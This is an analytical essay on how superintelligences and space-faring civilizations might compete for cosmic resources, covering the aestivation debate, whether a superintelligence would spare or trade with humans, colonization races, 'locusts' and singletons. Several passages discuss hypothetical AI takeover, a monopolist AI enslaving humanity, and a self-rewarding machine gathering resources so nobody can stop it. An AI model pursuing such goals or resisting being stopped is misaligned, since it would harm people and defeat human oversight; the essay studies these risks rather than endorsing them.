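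Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no need to wait. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this entropy has to go into the background radiation, but the universe is full of matter that could absorb it instead. Heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the cold object, until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space, so an ideal engine could erase as many today as in a trillion years.

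Waiting would help a civilization only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought that matter to a uniform temperature. The number of erasures remaining would then be proportional to R − 1 − ln R, where R is the temperature of the matter divided by that of space. For matter at 300 kelvin, this comes to about 94 if space is at 3 kelvin and 992 if space has cooled to 0.3 kelvin, so waiting would increase the total about tenfold. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out complications such as the thinning of the background radiation as space expands.

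If Sandberg and colleagues were right, a patient civilization with modest goals might have enough resources at home, although they note that a neighbour could expand and threaten it. The reply by Bennett and colleagues implies a stronger incentive to expand, because even lukewarm, inert matter would be useful. Its owner could build containers that trap some of the background radiation, then exploit the temperature differences that develop as space cools. The same reasoning applies to any project that uses up order, such as rearranging galaxies into works of art, so an agent with no interest in computation would also want the matter.

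### Whether it would leave us our sunlight

Humans need only a tiny part of what a superintelligence could use. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of area πR², where R is its radius of 6,371 kilometres. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, which is about 149.6 million kilometres, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is R²/(4d²), or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors, leave a gap for the Earth, and still capture more than 99.9999999% of the light.

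Our survival can look likely because a superintelligence would need only a very slight reason to spare us. Suppose it gave some weight to human survival and the rest to the amount of sunlight it captured. If the weight on human survival were more than 4.5 parts in ten billion, it would do better to leave a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion. A superintelligence whose goal has no limit and gives no weight to humans will prefer all the sunlight to nearly all of it, however much it already has. The disagreement is therefore about whether its goal would give humans exactly zero weight. A paperclip maximizer's goal would, but an AI that had learned from human writing might retain some slight concern for us. That concern could take a form we would hate, such as keeping a few people in storage.

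The sunlight calculation also understates the disadvantages of sparing us. A superintelligence would probably begin on Earth, where our land, metals and power stations would at first be almost all it could reach. Leaving them to us could slow its expansion from the start. Humans could also threaten it later, for example by building a rival.

### Whether it would trade with us

We might also survive by being useful to a superintelligence. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies economic models of bandits and autocrats to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. In its example, the superintelligence wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

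Thompson begins with a case in which humans can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the superintelligence's electricity. The superintelligence would rather steal than trade, but would rather trade than steal and be punished, so it trades if it expects punishment. Humans will punish theft only if doing so leaves them better off than putting up with it.

He then supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish, but that several equally strong ones each control a territory. Humans can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another. If the local superintelligence takes everything, it makes a large gain once and much smaller gains afterwards, because people leave. If it "skims" a moderate share, they stay. Suppose taking everything is worth 10, skimming is worth 6 in every period, and what remains after people have left is worth 2 in every period. Let δ,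 a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. It will skim if

δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

so δ must be at least 0.5. In words, it must be patient enough to care about the output it would lose. Humans also need somewhere better to go. If the rivals colluded, or all took everything, moving would be pointless.

A monopolist has no rivals, and humans can't escape from it. Thompson argues that it could still have a stake in their output, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more than the minimum. It would then do better to tax them than to take everything, provided it is patient enough, which the same inequality determines. He expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be very patient. The model applies only if human labour is worth having, even to a superintelligence that could make zinc more efficiently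 itself. Thompson thinks it might be, because the superintelligence could have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing nanomachines.

In his last model, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything and no stake in what happens afterwards. It can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so humans produce only enough for themselves and demand payment in advance for anything more. Once paid, they deliver, because otherwise the superintelligence would seize what little they had. If the trade is worth 5 to it and ignoring humans is worth 3, it will pay as long as it values a delayed gain at 60% or more of an immediate one. This works only if humans can refuse to work and the superintelligence gains more by ignoring them than by robbing them of their bare necessities.

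| Situation | What protects humans | If the protection works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Punishing costs less than being robbed | Trade | Theft |
| Rival superintelligences | People can leave, and the local ruler is patient | It skims a moderate share | It takes everything once, then people move to a rival that takes less |
| One monopolist | It values future human output and is patient | It taxes people | It takes everything, again and again |
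| One chance to take anything | People can withhold work, and it is willing to wait for delivery | It pays in advance | It ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

Thompson says that human welfare worsens from each situation to the next. This is true of the first three, where people trade freely in the first, lose a share of their output in the second, and also lose the chance to leave in the third. But his own payoffs for the last situation don't fit this pattern. If trade on credit works, humans get the full benefit of trade, their best possible result. If it fails, they are poor but nobody robs them, so they are still better off than under a monopolist that takes everything.

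All these models assume that humans provide something the superintelligence couldn't get with fewer resources by replacing them. Humans may not be worth the resources they consume, even if the superintelligence's computing power has better uses than making zinc. If the land, energy and matter that support a person could produce more zinc when used for a machine, a paperclip maximizer would do better with the machine. Patience could even work against us, because a patient superintelligence would be more willing to spend resources on building replacements. Thompson also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from us but does harm as a side effect. He suggests that we could offer it something in return for doing less harm, but it is hard to see what.

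The models also allow outcomes that most people would consider catastrophic. Thompson accepts that a monopolist might enslave humanity, and argues that it would then benefit from keeping its slaves healthy and educated if that raised their output. He also warns against trying to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. Such an AI has less reason to settle galaxies, but if it becomes powerful anyway, it also has less reason to leave people anything to live on.

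### Whether it would go on wanting anything

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence designed by humans would eventually lose interest in its goal. His example is a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered blocks. It scores 100 points for putting the blocks in order and loses one point per move, so a two-move solution scores 98. If the program can also rewrite its scoring rule, it can make every arrangement of the blocks score infinity. No solution can beat that, so it rewrites the rule and never does anything else. Its designers could try to prevent this, but Menezes argues that a superintelligence could, by definition, defeat any safeguard a human could devise.

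He thinks systems that arise through evolution are different, because those that don't try to persist die out. He therefore warns that better protection of a designed superintelligence's goal makes the system more dangerous. If it has trouble rewriting its goal, it stays active for longer and has more time to start an evolutionary process, whose products could then compete with humanity.

The standard reply, which Häggström gave to Müller and Cannon, is that an agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now. The puzzle program still has its original scoring rule when it decides whether to rewrite that rule. Under the original rule, spending one move on the rewrite and leaving the blocks out of order scores −1, whereas solving the puzzle scores 98. Menezes gets his result by having the program score the rewrite under the new rule.

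Omohundro makes the same point about his chess robot, which might keep a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can simply change the number, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. He expects agents to protect their goals except in unusual cases, such as when an agent adopts a desire for retaliation and reveals it to deter attacks.

This reply shows that an agent with the right kind of goal would not rewrite that goal, but engineers might not be able to build such an agent and could end up with one that cares only about a number in its own memory. Even that agent might want resources. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, the researcher Daniel Dewey argued that a machine absorbed in rewarding itself could still gather energy and space to make sure nobody stopped it. This would apply to a machine that wanted to keep its reward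 high for as long as possible, but not to Menezes's program after the rewrite, because all outcomes would then be equally good to it.

### When a benevolent system has to choose

A superintelligence that cared about everyone would still have to divide resources between people alive today and an expansion into space that could make room for many more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to begin settling the reachable universe. If the superintelligence left the Earth its sunlight, collecting this energy would take about ten millionths of a second longer.

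Even that could be too long for a superintelligence that simply added up lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates that each second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer simulated lives, so ten millionths of a second would mean about 10²⁴ fewer, more than 100 trillion times the number of people now alive. By its estimate for biological people, the same delay would mean at most about a billion fewer lives, far less than the roughly eight billion people who would die without sunlight. The superintelligence would therefore darken the Earth if it counted simulated people equally, but not if it counted only biological people.

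If the argument for aestivation were correct, a superintelligence and people today would also conflict over when to use energy. A joule that heats someone's home now could instead power up to 10³⁰ times as much computation in the distant future as it could today, so a system that wanted the largest total of computed lives would object to almost all of their energy use. Bennett and colleagues' reply removes this multiplier, but energy used today would still be unavailable later.

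Someone who always gives up the present for a larger future might never enjoy any of those futures. Once the superintelligence had settled one galaxy, the same calculation could favour sacrificing its inhabitants to reach the next one sooner. The reachable universe is finite, so the sacrifices would eventually have to end, but many generations might have lost their lives by then.

The conflict disappears on a strict person-affecting view, which gives no weight to the lives that faster expansion would create. People who give weight to future lives can also avoid it by accepting a rule against killing existing people, however many others would benefit. Following the rule would take only a small share of the endowment. Even setting aside the whole Solar System for present people and their descendants would use only one star out of the 10²¹ to 10²³ within reach. A human-aligned superintelligence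 would probably follow the rule, since nearly everyone wants to go on living. One built to create the greatest total value might not, unless its designers had included the rule in its goal.

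## How competition could burn the resources it wins

A single superintelligence could expand through space at whatever pace suited its goals. If several powers set out together, each has a reason to hurry, because a galaxy may go to whoever reaches it first. Hurrying takes fuel, which comes from the same matter the powers are trying to claim, so a race could use up much of what its winners gain. How much depends on how much more fuel faster travel takes, and on whether a power that wants to do something with its galaxies can keep pace with one that wants only to expand.

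### Hanson's wave of colonists

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses economic theory to predict how colonists would behave after such a race had gone on for many generations. Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A colony begins when a "seed", a self-replicating probe, lands at an oasis. The colony grows on local resources, then uses what it has built to launch more seeds. The first seed to land gets the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to one they have not reached. Doing so would mean policing seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

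Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony can act on its own values, and that no central authority controls the frontier. He does not assume that colonists are greedy. Suppose some colonies stay at their oasis to build concert halls, while others put everything into new seeds. The second group's descendants reach the next oases first, and their descendants reach the ones after that. Eventually everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who did whatever moved them forward fastest, even if most of the civilization would have preferred concert halls.

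The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next oases is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources the colony has at launch, after building a launch site, C is the resources needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. If G is greater than 1, colonies at the edge multiply, so they could leave a little sooner or fly a little farther between stops, lose more seeds on the way, and still not die out. Colonists who did this would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1. At that point, an oasis may have enough resources for a trillion seeds, but on average only one of them founds a new colony. The colony has used almost everything it produced to keep its place in the race.

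Competition also makes it worthwhile to put far more resources into tougher seeds. If every light year carries the same risk and one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the risk per light year raises the survival rate to one in a million. A colony could then send a million tougher seeds instead of a trillion ordinary ones and expect the same number to survive. It would do equally well even if each tougher seed took a million times the resources to build.

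Even the fastest colonists wait to leave an oasis until their colony's growth has begun to slow, because waiting while it grows quickly lets them launch many more seeds. Hanson infers that colonists who planned for this kind of race would not leave our Solar System in earnest until economic growth here had started to slow.

### What the fire would leave behind

Hanson compares the colonization wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling, meaning whatever supports rapid growth, and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass may take too long to give a competitive return, in which case frontier colonists would leave most starlight, stellar mass and interstellar gas alone. Those who fell behind would not stay to use these resources either, because they would share their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the frontier.

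This could explain why the sky looks unused. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. A wave of colonists might have passed through long ago and missed the Solar System, since the model implies that some oases always escape. The model also predicts things astronomers could check for, including a wall of fresh activity at some distance from us, a local shortage of the resources that best support fast growth, and perhaps wreckage from failed seeds.

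If Hanson is right about the tree trunks, most of the matter in the cosmic endowment would survive the race but go to waste unless someone later used it. He allows for slower waves, whose colonists would accept the poorer returns that the first colonists ignored. But a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed, would cover only about half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49.

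Colonists who stay behind could fill the gap sooner. In his later essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson points out that a colony loses almost nothing in the race if a few members remain when the seeds leave, so selection works against this behaviour only weakly. Those who remain can rebuild the oasis and resettle abandoned ones nearby, filling a region with life that would otherwise have been dead. How the residents use the region would then depend on the habits of the frontier colonists who happened to leave them there.

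Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He offers the model as a baseline for comparing other scenarios, and his estimate leaves plenty of room for futures in which the race stops early or never starts.

### The price of speed

Hanson leaves the cost of a seed as an unspecified function of its speed, so the model cannot tell us how much matter a race would burn. Physics supplies part of the answer. The energy needed to accelerate a probe of mass m to speed v is

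E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. This energy rises without limit as the probe approaches the speed of light, while the journey time barely changes. The table ignores the expansion of space and gives the energy as a multiple of mc², the energy in the probe's own mass.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy needed | Time to cross a billion light years |
|---|---|---|
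| 50% | 0.15 | 2,000 million years |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1,111 million years |
| 99% | 6.09 | 1,010 million years |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001 million years |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 1,000.1 million years |

Going from 90% to 99% of light speed takes about 4.7 times the energy for a 10% gain in speed. Going on to 99.9% multiplies the energy by another 3.5 for a gain of less than 1%. To brake from 90% of light speed, a probe with a perfect rocket must weigh at least 4.4 times as much as the payload it delivers, and from 99% it must weigh 14 times as much. With this extra mass included, launching the same payload at 99% of light speed takes about 15 times the energy needed at 90%.

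A civilization that cared about each extra fraction of a percent could burn nearly everything it owned. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, supposes that it makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. If its total mass is R, the probes need (γ − 1)fRc² and the fuel supplies (1 − f)Rc². Setting these equal gives γ = 1/f, and so

v = c√(1 − f²)

Burning half the matter gets the probes to 87% of light speed, and burning nine tenths gets them to 99.5%. Burning nine tenths of what then remains adds only half a percent. Over a billion light years, though, that gets them there about five million years sooner, which could decide who gets a galaxy.

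Sandberg nevertheless concludes that travelling fast would use little of the resources within reach. He calculates that the mass of one solar system, used for both probes and fuel, could send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of 10²² stars. Physical limits would also stop rivals from going ever faster to beat one another. At these speeds a grain of dust hits with the energy of a bomb, and thin interstellar gas strikes the probe as a beam of high-energy particles. Sandberg calculates that a probe shaped like a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor (γ) of about 12, or roughly 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

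Even an extremely high speed limit would leave most of the universe unburned. Sandberg considers a γ of 100 million, at which the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would become an obstacle. To launch at that speed, a civilization would need to harvest a region 464 times as wide as for a γ of 2. One solar system is enough for a γ of 2, so the faster launch would take at most about 100 million solar systems, which is a hundred-trillionth of 10²².

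A racer that burned its fuel immediately could also lose to one that gathered more resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival could reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the rival first spent between about 7 and 40 years gathering resources from neighbouring stars, it could launch faster probes and win, arriving after as little as 214 years in total. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the neighbouring stars itself. Waiting for better engines can also help. Over a billion light years, an improvement in speed of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

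Sandberg mentions an exception that could still cause great waste. Once rivals have reached the highest practical speed, the weaker one may send extra probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that some get through where its opponent's fail. This could consume any amount of matter. He also warns that colonies might lose contact with one another before agreeing on good rules, and then fight or use up resources too early.

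Hanson and Sandberg differ largely in how far they assume a single probe can fly. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one voyage, so colonists advance through many generations, and selection favours the fastest in each. Sandberg allows direct flights to distant galaxies. Colonization then takes so few generations that selection has little effect, and the choices of whoever launched the probes matter much more.

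### Whether a patient civilization could keep up with locusts

A locust is an agent that values expansion itself and makes no further use of what it takes. Imagine that a locust civilization and one that wants to create happy lives start expanding from neighbouring stars at the same time. The locusts never stop to build anything enjoyable, but they wouldn't necessarily win, because the other civilization could postpone building too. Its probes could expand just as fast until they reached the farthest galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives.

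The main handicap would be the extra instructions the probes had to carry. Each probe would already need an AI, a map of the sky and a large technical library. A description of what to do after the race might add a billionth to this data, and data storage might make up only a small part of the probe's weight. If the instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the patient civilization would be a hundredth of a light year behind when the locusts had travelled ten billion light years. That is less than four days at the speed of light, and chance collisions with dust would make a bigger difference.

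If there were no limit on how far anyone could travel, even this tiny handicap would eventually let the locusts surround their rivals. But only part of our universe is reachable, which prevents this. The limit also gives the patient civilization a natural time to stop burning fuel, because there is nowhere left to go from the last reachable galaxies.

But the patient civilization must keep its goals throughout the race. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, so probes need not mutate as living things do. A more serious danger is that the civilization's descendants will deliberately change their goals. Any that settle down too early will lose territory, and any that come to enjoy racing for its own sake will become locusts.

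Even if the patient civilization kept up and the two sides divided the reachable universe equally, the locusts would waste their half, in addition to whatever both sides had burned while competing. The argument also assumes that the patient civilization could defend a galaxy long enough to use it.

### Races that agreement could end

The strategy-stealing assumption generalizes the case for the patient civilization. It is the claim that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain power, and so have no inherent disadvantage. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way, and differ only in how they eventually use them.

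Two such agents might still ruin each other by racing. Suppose each owns half of one galaxy and both want a second. Each can burn some of what it owns, and it wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. If one burns a and the other burns b, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

galaxies. When neither can do better by changing its own choice, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, or half of everything it owned. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had a whole galaxy's worth. Both would welcome an agreement, so the difficulty is to make one that neither can secretly break.

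If one of them is replaced by a locust that cares only about its share of the new galaxy, the locust burns everything it has. Its rival's best reply is to burn about 0.21 galaxies, which wins it 29% of the new galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 galaxies in total. The two might still make a deal in which the locust takes three quarters of the new galaxy without a fight. The locust would gain more territory than by racing, and its rival would have 0.75 galaxies instead of 0.59. But the locust can demand this much because it loses nothing it values by racing, and three quarters of the new galaxy still goes to waste. If the locust valued burning resources for its own sake, it might gain nothing even from this deal.

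The example assumes that extra spending always wins more territory. If Sandberg is right, this exaggerates the pressure to burn resources, because extra fuel gains nothing once every probe is travelling at the highest practical speed. The lottery tickets would then be the only remaining reason to burn resources.

The strategy-stealing assumption can also fail against rivals that are not locusts. A good agent might refuse to lie, steal or kill. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, so an agent that wanted to prevent these could not copy it without causing them. Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans when their rivals have no one to protect. An agent that does not mind what its descendants value does not have to spend resources on keeping their goals stable. Some values may be easier to persuade others to adopt. Agents that do not stop to reflect could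 launch first, even if reflection would have shown them that they were making a mistake by their own standards.

Threats also favor reckless agents over cautious ones. A reckless agent can credibly threaten to destroy what both sides want, and a cautious one may have to give way. If it does, the reckless agent ends up with more, even if there is no race and no resources are burned.

Each of these examples sets good values against a rival chosen to exploit a weakness, but a bad agent could also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Some possible set of values very likely has an advantage over ours, but only some of those rivals would ever exist. Locusts are especially worrying because competition could produce them even if nobody designed them. Agents that begin to value growth for its own sake tend to grow faster than those that treat it as a means, so a long contest pushes everyone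 toward valuing growth for its own sake. Preventing this might take a power strong enough to forbid the creation of locusts, and such a power would be dangerous too.

### How selection could remove consciousness and leisure

Hanson expects frontier colonists to spend almost nothing on luxuries, because those resources could go into growth instead. The same reasoning could apply to minds. Those that rest, play or enjoy music will fall behind if their competitors spend that time working. And if conscious experience uses computing power without making a mind more effective, unconscious competitors could do the same work with less computing power.

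Bostrom described two versions of this danger in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one, people who exist as software hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs, until the economy is full of intelligent activity and no conscious person remains. In the other, people stay conscious but spend their lives doing dull, intensive work. Humour, art and play may have survived until now partly because they advertise health and ability to potential partners and allies. If people could verify one another's abilities directly, these displays would lose that advantage.

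In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some traits spread more than others. AI systems could meet these conditions without reproducing biologically, because companies copy and modify the systems that serve them best. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that does not. Hendrycks argues that this pressure would favour systems that gain influence at human expense, even if nobody wanted that result.

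The conditions also suggest how to weaken selection. Exact copying reduces variation, and an agreement among companies could stop the least scrupulous systems from spreading fastest. Hanson's model also needs certain conditions to hold, namely enough variety among colonists, enough stability from parent to child, and enough generations for the fastest colonists to take over.

Even strong selection might not eliminate consciousness. Frontier colonists would need intelligence to build spacecraft and solve unfamiliar problems. If any mind able to understand itself and its surroundings is conscious, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that the colonists need. Nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious. Hanson thinks that frontier colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives. Leisure is more vulnerable than consciousness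 because it takes time away from growth.

People could also separate competing from enjoying the results. Unconscious machines could do the work, fight the wars and settle the galaxies, while their conscious owners lived on a share of the proceeds. Competition would then determine what the machines were like, but the owners could still choose how to spend their income. This depends on the owners keeping control of their machines, and on their share being small enough that taking it does not make them lose to their competitors.

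### Whether a settled cosmos would be at war

Competition for resources could also turn violent. In Nautilus in 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that settling space might make human extinction more likely. People on different worlds would evolve apart and, much faster, redesign their bodies and minds. They would also develop different languages, religions and governments. One group might eventually be unable to tell what another intended, or even whether its members were conscious. Each group would have a reason to arm itself and would see the other's weapons as a sign of hostility. This problem, known as the security dilemma, can lead to war even when everyone has peaceful intentions.

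On Earth, a state with police and courts can remove the need for everyone to carry weapons. Torres thinks distance rules this out in space. A call for help from the planet Gliese 581 d, about 20 light years away, would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take another 80 to get there. Deterrence would also be unreliable. Among billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and a powerful enough first strike might leave nobody to retaliate. A species that merely feared a future attack could then have good reason to strike first.

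A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that war between stars would rarely be worthwhile. Defenders would have an orders-of-magnitude advantage in intelligence, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. If they were about to lose, they could destroy most of what the attackers had come for. Attackers who wanted matter could get it more easily elsewhere, because billions of stars would remain undefended even if colonists had settled 99% of the galaxy.

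The reply also questions whether anyone could build the most extreme weapons. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in more than 3,000 stars like the Sun, and the destruction would last tens of millions of years. Torres also mentions a weapon that might shift empty space into a more stable state, starting a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. The reply calls this pure speculation because physicists do not know whether space is in a state that would allow it.

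These points count heavily against wars of plunder but less against wars of fear, because someone who attacks to remove a threat does not mind if the defenders burn their own resources. According to the reply, aggression should fade once minds no longer depend on biological evolution, but the security dilemma can arise even between minds that are not aggressive. Hanson's frontier would also impose a new kind of selection after biological evolution had ended.

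Part of the reply supports the worry about locusts. Its argument that pointless goals would not survive uses the example of a "spaceship maximizer" fighting a paperclip maximizer, in which the spaceship maximizer wins easily and spreads its values across the universe. This is a reason to expect fewer paperclip maximizers, but an agent that wants ever more spaceships would be little better.

Torres's argument is also weaker at short distances. According to the reply, signals cross the Solar System in minutes or hours, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. People on Earth would also become more diverse if they could redesign themselves, and would live much closer to one another's weapons. Staying at home would therefore not remove the danger, and would leave space to any alien species that chose to expand.

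### How much depends on defence

Both the patient civilization and the reply to Torres rely on settled systems being easy to defend. Hanson agrees that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, since an attacker must carry everything across interstellar space. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing resources that someone else has claimed, because the owner could destroy them first. He makes an exception for attackers who want something other than resources.

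Destroying a settlement could be much easier than capturing it. At 90% of light speed, a one-kilogram projectile carries as much energy as about 28 million tons of TNT. The most productive structures around a star might be enormous collectors that could not dodge, so their owners might have to use smaller, scattered machines that were safer but less efficient. Hanson accepts that long-range weapons might require few resources, and expects colonists to hide and move unpredictably if so.

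| What attackers can do cheaply | What happens to a civilization that wants to use its resources |
|---|---|
| Neither seize nor destroy settled systems | It keeps what it reaches first and spends little on defence |
| Destroy settled systems, but not seize them | It has to hide, disperse or arm, and reckless rivals can threaten it |
| Seize settled systems | It has to match its rivals' weapons, and locusts could take everything |

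Suppose there is an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and that locusts would take everything if it doesn't. Leaving locusts unchecked would then reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. The 80% is a rough guess, and the calculation ignores whatever the locusts reach first. If they started level with everyone else and claimed half the universe even when defence had the advantage, the expected loss would be 60%. The 20% figure makes sense only if locusts start late or with very few resources.

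The best opportunity to restrain colonists would come early. Hanson argues that while the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced forces could overtake any colonists who broke the rules. Once growth slows and enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, the centre can no longer control the frontier with threats or rewards.

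## Whether one dominant power could form, last and prevent the waste

A singleton, or single supreme power, would be best placed to stop colonists from racing one another while they are still close to Earth. But it would have to form early enough and last long enough to do so, and people would have to accept the danger of giving anyone that much power.

### What a single power could do

Bostrom favours a good singleton because it could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Every country in an arms race might prefer that nobody arm, yet none can safely stop alone. A singleton could forbid the race. It could also prevent a race for territory in space, because it would have the power to tax its territory and decide who gets which part. If it gave each group a share of the galaxies and enforced the division, nobody would gain territory by arriving sooner, and colonists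 could save most of the fuel they would otherwise burn racing.

A singleton could also protect things that put those who have them at a disadvantage, such as leisure. Bostrom suggests that it could change which traits help people or machines to multiply, for example by taxing those that do nothing but grow. If people created a singleton before anyone had a superintelligence, it might also stop the first state or company to build a superintelligence from taking enormous resources from everyone else.

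Bostrom's singleton could contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. It also need not be intrusive, since a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable. A moral code whose followers favour one another might even take the place of a ruler. Once enough people followed the code, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join.

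Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites the long trend towards larger social organization, and says better surveillance, communication and lie detection could help a singleton form. Disasters can also create demand for central authority, as when the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he says cryptography could make some kinds of central control harder.

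History also gives some reason to doubt that one dominant power would form and last. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the Earth's remaining habitable time. The trend gives us reason to expect larger powers, but there could still be several of them.

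### How one could form

The quickest route to dominance is an early lead in AI that improves itself. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such an AI's growth could keep speeding up, making a small lead decisive. For example, the leading AI's capability might double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. A rival three months behind on the same path would have 84% of the leader's capability after a year, 50% after 21 months and about 21% after 23 months and a week. If every doubling took 12 months, the rival would stay at 84%.

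Hanson doubts that AI will take off so suddenly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he objects that only a sudden takeoff, among the scenarios MacAskill offers, seems even remotely able to put one power in control forever. A lead might also disappear. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite analysts who expect espionage to erase any advantage. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. They themselves worry most that the AI itself would win, because countries hurrying to be first would neglect safety.

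A human project might also become a world government without planning to. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the project's board would decide whom its superintelligence obeys. If AI soon did more than 99% of the world's work, the board would then decide what happened to everyone else.

Conquest might not require such a sudden change. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. This exaggerates the effect, because Britain's economy became about 17 times larger relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. To reach 95%, its economy would have to become about six times larger again relative to the rest.

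Even 95% might not be enough against nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery that threatens Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would alone. Assadi observes that, conversely, a country that found an easy way to block nuclear missiles and kept it secret might be able to conquer the world without growing any richer.

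States or AI systems could also form a singleton by agreement, if they could trust one another to keep it. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of whatever they are disputing. But the extra resources would make that country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

Assadi describes several possible remedies. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it. AI systems might show one another their code to prove that they would keep the agreement. But reading a program's code does not always reveal what the program does. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software to inspect nuclear warheads that looked reliable but could be made to give false results. The winning program could be made to accept an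 object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi adds that if future AI systems resemble today's, they may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

### Tivy's case that no singleton could last

Wolf Tivy argued in *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023) that any power that took over the world would lose both its values and its unity. If he is right, such a power could at best postpone the competition.

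Tivy begins with values. Any goal depends on a simplified picture of the world, which goes out of date as the agent changes the world. Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but he thinks liberty's success has made the idea ambiguous and sometimes harmful. A superintelligence would change the world much faster. If its goal were to protect persons, it might have to decide what counts as a person once minds could divide, merge and copy themselves.

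This is a good reason to doubt that anyone today could write down a detailed ideal that would still make sense in a million years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that one power could last, because a ruler whose values change can stay in control. Preventing a race into space also requires much less than a complete account of what is good. A ban on launching probes without permission would have to be reinterpreted as technology changed, but people with very different ideas of liberty could enforce it. Disruption may also slow, which MacAskill expects to happen as civilization runs out of things to invent.

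Tivy also argues that a large agent has to divide its work, and that the parts develop interests of their own, as armies, cities and industries do. Calculation can't settle every disagreement. To find out whether industrial machinery or self-replicating nanotechnology is the better basis for a civilization, a superintelligence might have to build both, and the two systems would then compete for space. An outside enemy can force such factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none, so Tivy expects its parts to turn on one another and the resulting wars to destroy every value that does not help someone win.

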